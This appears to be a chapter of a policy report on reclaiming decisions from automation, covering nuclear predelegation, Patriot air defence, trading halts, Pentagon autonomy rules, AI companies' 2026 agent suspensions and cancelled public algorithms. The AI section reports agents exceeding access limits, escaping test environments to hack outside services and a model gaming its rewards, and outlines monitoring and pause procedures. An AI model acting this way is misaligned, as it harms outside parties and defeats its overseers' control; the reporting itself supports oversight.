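Michael, by contrast, said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind its rivals. Having several suppliers on the same network should make it easier to drop one, since another will already have approval and some experienced users. But it doesn't preserve the staff and skills that the military would need to work without any of them. One official at the conference where Michael spoke told Vincent that he had banned his team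 from bringing him any work they had not run through AI at least once.

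## Decisions faster than people in air defence and stock markets

Analysts who used Claude in Maven could have done the same work by hand, given enough staff and time. But more staff do not help when people have only seconds to decide. A short-range ballistic missile arrives a few minutes after launch, and trading programs send thousands of orders in a second. Armed forces and stock exchanges therefore let machines act while people supervise. Exchanges also have a routine way to stop the machines, which armed forces at war mostly lack.

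### Nuclear orders given in advance

American presidents faced this problem before computers could take the decision, so they delegated it to people. Wellerstein's *NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"* (2020) records that a 1956 policy left the use of nuclear weapons to the president but allowed him to authorise it in advance, which historians call predelegation. Dwight Eisenhower did so because a Soviet attack might kill him or leave no time to reach him. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he first let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In late 1959 he approved wider instructions for the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air Commands.

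A later release of documents by the National Security Archive shows how the authority varied with the attack:

- Against incoming bombers, or submarines about to fire missiles at the United States, senior commanders could act without consulting the president.
- If Soviet forces attacked American troops abroad, a commander had to make every effort to reach the president. If he failed, he could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces but not against Soviet territory.
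- If Soviet forces attacked the United States itself and nobody could reach the president, the head of Strategic Air Command was to strike the Soviet Union.

Commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons lasted only until they could reach the president or his successor. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording and wanted only six or seven commanders to read it. But the instructions did not clearly distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on troops abroad, so a general could have started a nuclear war if Soviet tanks had overrun American forces in West Germany.

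In January 1961, days after John F. Kennedy took office, his aide McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate who could not reach him might start "the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions that allowed this in force through the Cuban missile crisis. By January 1963 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had concluded that only the president should decide, because a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version of them, and Johnson did. During that year's election campaign Johnson publicly denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement, but he never corrected the denial.

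Johnson narrowed the authority in October 1968. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, found that the earlier orders called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. They applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and no matter which country had launched it. The new orders allowed commanders to make a limited response against the country that had attacked and required them to answer conventional attacks with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson that the old orders were "dangerous." Johnson's civilian and military advisers all supported the change.

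Johnson did not end predelegation, and its present status is secret. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair found signs that it continued until at least the late 1980s. Unnamed sources said in 1998 that some elements still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

### Why a deterrent is hard to withdraw

An enemy who believes that killing the president would prevent retaliation has a reason to strike first. Giving others advance authority to retaliate removes that reason. A president who withdraws this authority makes his country vulnerable again while his rival keeps its missiles. Fear of the rival therefore keeps the delegation in place, as in the two-country ratchet.

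Experience does little to help a president decide. Suppose the yearly chance of a Soviet attack is 1 in 1,000 with the authority and 3 in 1,000 without it. Twenty years of peace would then be 98% likely with the authority and 94% without it. After 20 years of peace, a president cannot tell whether the authority prevented a war or only added the risk of a commander's mistake.

Secrecy complicates this argument, because a secret order deters only an enemy who suspects it exists. In theory, a president could have secretly revoked the order and kept most of the deterrent effect. But he would have lost the means to retaliate if deterrence failed, which suggests that presidents also wanted the authority for fighting a war. Secrecy also had a diplomatic purpose, because Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allies who learned of the instructions would try to restrict American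 nuclear weapons or even expel American forces.

Better protection for the president and his successors would reduce the need for predelegation. The government began elaborate plans for this under Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, but Burr notes that nobody has disclosed whether these plans replaced predelegation. The choice of weapon also matters, because a president who regained contact could recall a bomber for hours after take-off but could not recall a ballistic missile. Instructions in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the commander to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets.

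### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot is an American air defence system that uses radar, a control station and missile launchers to destroy aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if a soldier approves, and in automatic mode, it fires unless a soldier stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a short-lived 1970s system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the US Army introduced it in 1984, the guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode.

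In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq's Scud missiles came too fast for soldiers to work through each interception, so crews switched their air defence systems to automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the army came home proud of the system and began to rely on automatic mode. It then used less experienced crews and trained them less.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first aircraft was a British Tornado with a crew of two, both of whom died. The system had classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. Commanders then wanted targets checked again before any shot, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby.

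The new arrangement failed when radar interference produced a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the target, found a US Navy F-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot. The standby rule had restored the need for human approval before firing, but the officer did not realise that the order amounted to approval.

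The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. The board traced the shoot-downs of friendly aircraft to several faults. The electronic equipment for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and radars and command posts shared too little information. The operating rules were largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

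Even a tiny error rate is dangerous when so many friendly aircraft are flying. The board said Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With one million observations and an error rate of one in 500,000, the system would have mistaken two friendly aircraft for targets.

### What crews can supervise

The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. Hawley agrees that the crews were badly prepared, but he doubts that people can do this job reliably at all. He says the general who asked him to investigate described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". This is the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described in industrial plants. Hawley thinks a system supervised by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and he says he no longer knows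 what adequate training would be.

He had described these dangers in a 1992 paper and warned the army's developers, without effect. He still does not want to abolish automatic mode, because a crew that insists on approving every shot will be overwhelmed if many missiles arrive at once. He wants crews to use hard cases to learn when to trust the system, and designers to give them more points at which they can intervene. Patriot's automatic mode gave even an alert operator very few such points.

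The US Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, made the quickest change. After the F-18 incident, it withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get approval, though luckily no more missiles came after the change.

The Air Force still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017. By then the Army had added more checks before a launch and was teaching crews to question the system's output. But it had not lengthened their training much, soldiers still left the job before they became truly proficient, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests.

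### Rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists quotes its definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some human-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against attacks too fast for a manual response are exempt from that review.

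According to Breaking Defense, a January 2023 revision of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons systems added a flowchart and a working group to guide weapons programmes through the process, but no major new limits. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the directive still requires commanders and operators to use the weapons with appropriate care and within the law of war.

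On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump ordered the department to rewrite the directive. It had 90 days (DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026), until early September (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, worried that a hurried revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to use their own judgement. A Senate panel has approved its own rules (Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It is unclear whether the department met its deadline.

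The wording matters because a change of policy could make some weapons autonomous overnight, without any new technology, much as Patriot crews could change modes with a switch. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that certain weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

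Other decisions in autumn 2026 favoured speed. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply drones and robots across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is due to begin work by October 2027. On 28 September Hegseth had signed a memo on defences against drones, which tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* notes that the memo speeds up approvals but does not change the rules for operating the equipment. However, anyone who rejects a request must now sign an explanation, so the person who wants to wait has to justify waiting.

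The United States and China have a separate understanding on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. The statement is not a treaty and provides no way to check that either side complies. It also would not have ruled out Eisenhower's instructions, because the commanders who received them were human. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported that security experts from both countries had called for guardrails on military AI, including in nuclear weapons.

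### How exchanges stop trading

American stock exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts, known as circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. Under the thresholds in force since 2013, exchanges compare the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with its previous day's close. If that close was 5,000, the rules work as follows.

| Fall | Index level | Before 3.25 p.m. | From 3.25 p.m. |
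|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | All trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | 4,350 | Trading stops for another 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | 4,000 | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

During a halt, traders can cancel orders and enter new ones. The exchanges then restart trading in each share with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price.

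The present thresholds are a response to the flash crash of 6 May 2010. In a joint report that September, the American securities and futures regulators said an investment company had used a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. At its lowest point that afternoon, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%.

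At 2.45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. That was too short for people to work out what was happening, but long enough for selling to ease and buyers to return, and the price recovered. Trading in individual shares was still chaotic. Many firms had switched off their own programs, which left so few offers that some shares sold for a cent and others for 100,000 dollars. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Researchers disagree about how much the one large sale mattered, and a British trader later admitted placing deceptive orders in the same market that day.

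The market-wide circuit breaker played no part in the recovery, because the rules then required a 10% fall to trigger it, and a fall of that size did not count after 2.30 p.m. Regulators later lowered the thresholds and added pauses for individual shares.

The new thresholds stopped the whole market for the first time in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. Each halt followed a 7% fall.

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
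|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30 a.m. | Down 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12.56 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

The exchanges stopped and reopened as planned all four times. It is harder to say whether the halts helped investors, because nobody can observe the same days without them. The index closed lower than it was at the halt on three of the four days, but a halt is meant to give people time to think, and they may reasonably decide that shares are worth less.

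### Knight Capital and China's four-day breaker

A market-wide halt does not protect against a fault inside one firm. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order of October 2013, Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held a function that the firm had stopped using years earlier, and the new orders activated it. This old code kept sending orders to the market without recording that earlier ones had gone through. Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

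Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. When staff did respond, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to those as well. The broad index hardly moved that day, so the market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered. Knight could have disconnected from the exchanges, losing a morning's business, but it had no automatic limit that would have done so, and its staff did not know what was wrong.

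A trading halt can also frighten the investors it is meant to calm, as happened in China. On 4 January 2016 its exchanges introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The index hit both thresholds that day. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the scheme that evening.

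The thresholds were too close together. Suppose a fund has to raise cash today and the index has just reopened after falling 5%. A further two-point drop would stop trading until tomorrow, so the fund's manager sells at once, and so does everyone in the same position. Economists call this the magnet effect. The first two American thresholds are six points apart, which gives sellers less reason to rush. Chinese investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, so the breaker probably worsened the decline without causing all of it.

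### The cost of pausing alone

One explanation for the difference between the two fields is that an exchange can halt trading for everyone at once. A halt gives no trader an advantage over a rival, because neither can trade. An air defence unit cannot make the enemy stop firing. If a missile takes five minutes to arrive, a 15-minute pause is long enough for three salvos, one after another, to land unopposed.

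The Patriot case fits this explanation. The Air Force could take away the units' authority to fire because Iraq had launched few missiles, and this did no harm because Iraq launched no more. An air defence that faces no attack can pause almost as safely as an exchange. The risk of pausing therefore depends more on how exposed the side that pauses will be than on whether the machine fires missiles or trades shares.

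The trading failures show that a pause can go wrong even where a short interruption does little harm. Knight could have stopped trading on its own but did not, because nobody there understood the fault in time. In the flash crash, many firms did stop on their own, which was sensible for each firm but left the market with almost no buyers. In China, the exchanges halted trading for everyone, and people sold faster because they expected the halt. Rules can include a pause when the interruption does little harm, but whether it works also depends on people recognising the fault, stopping the right component and having no reason to rush before the halt begins.

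Two rival states could each lose less by pausing together, but no authority can stop both of them the way an exchange can halt trading for everyone. Under the Lima statement each government restrains itself, and neither can easily inspect the other's command systems to check that it has. Johnson's change in 1968 was easier to make alone because he gave up a strike on a country that had not attacked, which did nothing to deter the one that had, and he kept the power to retaliate.

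Trading halts have never put people back in charge of the market. After each halt in March 2020, the trading programs started again, and exchanges had no plan for human traders to take over if the programs did not restart. The Air Force went further in 2003, when it moved the decision to fire from the Patriot units to its own controllers, who still made that decision 14 years later. That arrangement has not been tested in the kind of heavy missile attack for which Hawley thinks automatic mode is necessary.

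## AI companies that suspended their own AI agents in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended some of their own AI agents after the agents accessed computer systems that were meant to be off limits. Both companies restarted most of the work within weeks. The agents had been doing a growing share of the companies' research, and people did not take that research back over as a result of the suspensions.

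### How much research the companies had delegated

Most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports in a published index that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution about the exact numbers. OpenAI claimed in a September post, *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities.

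Claude also wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its internal repositories in May 2026, up from single digits before early 2025, according to Fudan University's summary of the company's figures. But a large share of the code does not mean an equally large gain in speed. If a 100-hour project includes 40 hours of coding and AI makes the coding five times faster, the project still takes 68 hours, so the researcher works about 1.5 times as fast.

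Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

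### What the companies stopped

On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had suspended an internal trial of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model had got around restrictions on what it could access.

In a more serious incident that came to light the same month, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had responded by pausing part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes.

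Anthropic then checked its own records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It described its halts on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that in September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error.

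| What stopped | Trigger | Start | End | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff use of one long-running model | The model got around access restrictions | Undisclosed | Several weeks before 20 July, for limited use | New tests, and monitoring of whole sessions |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack | July | After two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
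| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The attack, and signs that its Astra model had dangerous hacking ability | Undisclosed | 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Anthropic: hacking tests on unreleased models | Claude's unauthorised access during tests | Undisclosed | By 31 August | Software that blocks escape attempts, and rules for outside testers |
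| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | The same incidents | Undisclosed | Mostly by 31 August | Similar blocking software, and manual review of some environments |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | A research model's internet access | 20 September | 1 October | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |

Anthropic has not said when its halts began. They probably began in late July or early August, because it started reviewing its test records on 23 July.

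The September date is also somewhat uncertain. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI said it resumed 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, placed the decision on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI may have stopped some of the work first and the rest later.

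None of these suspensions stopped a whole company. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the August pause "narrower than the word implies", and OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests throughout. It restarted the largest run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

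### Why the companies could stop quickly

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI owned the models, ran them on computers it controlled and bore the cost of stopping them. Its managers did not depend on outside contractors and reluctant users to carry out the order, as Hegseth did at the Pentagon, and few customers could have built their work around models still in training.

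OpenAI has since made stopping the default response to a serious alarm. If its monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default in Patriot's automatic mode, because the agent is supposed to be stopped if doubt remains.

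A model in training is also easier to restore than a benefits office whose experienced officials have retired, because its developers can return to an earlier copy. In February, Anthropic saw signs that an unreleased model was learning to game its rewards instead of doing the tasks. Its engineers went back to a copy from three days earlier, changed the practice tasks and resumed training. The company lost three days of training and the time spent on the repairs.

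But the companies could stop only what they had noticed. The office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the company's incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure, and the office complained that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that it generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, and only after the tests had finished. OpenAI also concedes in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Both companies were able to shut their agents down but learned too late that they needed to, a danger Wiener had warned of in 1959.

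### Why the pauses were short

The companies say they restarted because they had fixed the problems. Before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. In September OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found flaws that let them reach the internet, and the company fixed those flaws before it resumed.

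OpenAI also decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. It had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but it was also the company paying for the delay. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Because OpenAI controlled everything, it could suspend and restart its agents without anyone else's agreement.

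The safeguards are expensive. OpenAI says that meeting its new standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that monitoring its agents takes about 20% as much computing power as the agents themselves use.

Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum. A few days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. By the end of the month, it had become the second of the leading AI companies to reveal a pause in advanced training (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Anthropic says the pause in higher-risk training lasted several weeks and had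 mostly ended by 31 August. If "several weeks" means at least three, the pause had probably begun before the company said it did not need to slow down. Anthropic could reply that halting some environments did not slow the company as a whole.

### Pausing while rivals continue

Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026 in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recalls. Under the new policy, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the careful company would lose ground and less careful companies would build the most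 capable models.

If every company adopted this condition, at most one would have to pause at any time, because only one can have a significant lead. When two companies are level, neither would have to. The new policy still allows a pause, and Anthropic did halt part of its training that summer. But it also leaves a company free not to pause, and the old promise was meant for when a company would lose the most by pausing.

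In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics suspected the companies of wanting rules that would shut out competitors, thought them naive about China, and asked why they needed the government to stop work they could stop themselves.

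The suspensions partly support that last objection, because OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work without any law. However, they gained little time. OpenAI's two pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, add up to 25 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two to study current models could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A company might pause for 25 days on its own to repair its security, but Amodei wants companies to coordinate so that they can pause for longer without losing their commercial position.

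In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he expects great benefits from the technology. He also believes companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example that its rivals will copy, and thinks this works best if the company is ahead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off. He argues that Anthropic's effort to lead encourages others to race and that the safety standard it sets is far too low. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example.

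### Anthropic's delay without an incident

The second essay, published on 30 November, announced a delay that no incident had forced. Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted better security and better-behaved models first, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and would recover some of the lost time.

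Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the wait as a way to slow AI's improvement of itself. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for every leading company. UNN attributes the gap between Anthropic's wait and his proposal to investors, who want new models quickly.

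The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the waiting period is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and says that Amodei is offering to slow to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability, in which case waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days.

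Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a different complaint, that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Only the company knew the original date, only it will see the training begin, and it decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. Anthropic meanwhile released new models on 22 September and 9 November. The article accepts that some delay was real, because Anthropic had already disclosed one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors.

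Outside evaluators could address part of this complaint. Amodei proposed in September that companies give them the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. They could confirm when a training run starts, but they could not make the company wait. Amodei says only a law can ensure that all companies comply.

### Research that did not return to people

A suspension temporarily withdraws one permission. To return the research to people, a company would have to give its scientists and engineers the tasks that AI now does and accept a slower pace. The 2026 suspensions instead created some new work for AI systems. AI agents tested OpenAI's defences during the September pause, and automated investigators now examine what other agents do. OpenAI expects models "to soon drive most security work".

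In the spring, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from model training to safeguards, to strengthen the company's defences. Claude continued to write most of the company's code.

Anthropic's experience in April suggests that it would be hard for people to take back even the work of checking. The company was producing practice tasks for its models faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge each one the software flagged. It froze all changes for about a month, rebuilt the review process and found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and faulty environments stayed in use.

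The 14-day rule comes closest to withdrawing AI from research, since it bars the newest model from one kind of work. Older versions of Claude can still do that work during the two weeks. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic's researchers would need nearly two years without AI to make the progress they now make in one, a much longer delay than six weeks.

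## Automated systems that governments did withdraw

The automated systems resumed operating when the trading halts and the AI companies' pauses ended. But governments have permanently abandoned some automated systems and banned others before using them. Two research teams have collected examples.

### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, identified 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Between February and September 2020, the team, from a research group called the Data Justice Lab, asked experts in different countries for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites.

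Governments stopped using 31 of these systems, cancelled nine others after a pilot or test, and cancelled three during development. The remaining 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition. Redden and colleagues warn that some police forces may have tried the technology through outside suppliers before the ban. Even so, only about half of the 61 cases clearly involve a government taking back a decision it had handed over.

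| Reason for the decision | Systems |
|---|---|
| Doubts within government about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical official review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Supplier stopped offering the system | 3 |

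The reasons overlap, with an average of 2.4 per system. "Legal action" is a broad category, since nine of its 19 cases are city council bans. The count for effectiveness may be too high, because agencies may find it less embarrassing to admit that a tool worked poorly than that it was unfair or illegal.

Official reviews or legal challenges ended 18 of the 31 systems in use. Some had run for years. Michigan's automated fraud assessments for unemployment benefit lasted two years, and the Los Angeles police used PredPol, a crime-prediction program, for 11. The Michigan system wrongly accused thousands of people and, like Robodebt, left them to prove their innocence. The German state of Baden-Württemberg avoided a long dispute by inviting outside experts to review a crime-prediction system while still testing it. Their findings contributed to the state's decision not to adopt the system.

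### From discovery to "death"

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 algorithms that critics campaigned against, including private products such as chatbots and hiring tools. When the paper was written, 24 had been abandoned and 16 were still in use. The paper counts a system as abandoned if at least one user had dropped it, so the 24 include PredPol, which many police departments kept.

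The campaigns tended to go through six phases, though some skipped a phase or went back to an earlier one:

- Discovery. People learn that a system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before a report made it public.
- Diagnosis. Critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home-care nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients.
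- Dissemination. Critics publicise what they have found. Oregon decided to drop a tool for predicting child abuse two weeks after the Associated Press reported on it, following four years of work.
- Dialogue. The owner responds, often with a denial. An official at an American eating disorder charity accused a woman of lying about harmful advice from its chatbot, then retracted the accusation.
- Decision. The owner repairs the system, keeps it or drops it, or a court or legislature forces the issue.
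- Death. The owner stops using the system and deals with its effects. Most owners never reconsidered the decisions it had already made.

Companies dropped consumer products faster than governments dropped systems that judge people. Someone using a chatbot knows it is there and can complain or stop using it, but a person with a government risk score may not know the score exists. Systems that other work depended on were also harder to remove. When courts struck down benefit algorithms, officials had to quickly find another way to make the decisions.

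Most of the owners who abandoned an algorithm did so by choice. Courts could compel unwilling owners, but this took years. Lawyers for people receiving home care in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before they won a settlement over a benefits algorithm. Banning a type of system by law was much quicker. Critics did better when they learned of a system before its launch, could test it themselves and got press coverage. Where an owner had openly stated a system's purpose, such as cutting costs or watching a building, critics could campaign against that purpose as well as the software's mistakes.

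An algorithm that one city drops may remain in use in others. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, the company renamed itself Geolitica. Public records showed that it had contracts with dozens of American cities. In 2023 SoundThinking, another police technology company, acquired intellectual property from Geolitica and still maintains versions of the prediction software.

### Home care in Arkansas

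Johnson and colleagues' first example of an abandoned algorithm comes from Arkansas. The state's ARChoices programme pays for aides who help elderly and disabled people to wash, dress and eat at home. It is part of Medicaid, the American public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person received. In January 2016 the state merged two older programmes into ARChoices and gave that decision to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs.

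The algorithm sorted people into groups by their diagnoses and their answers to questions about their needs, and each group had a set number of hours. Most people could receive fewer than 40 hours a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, whereas the older programmes had allowed up to 48 or 56. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a briefing from the lawyers for people who lost hours, reports that the head of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. In one federal trial, the state's software and the founder of the RUGs system produced different results for the same person.

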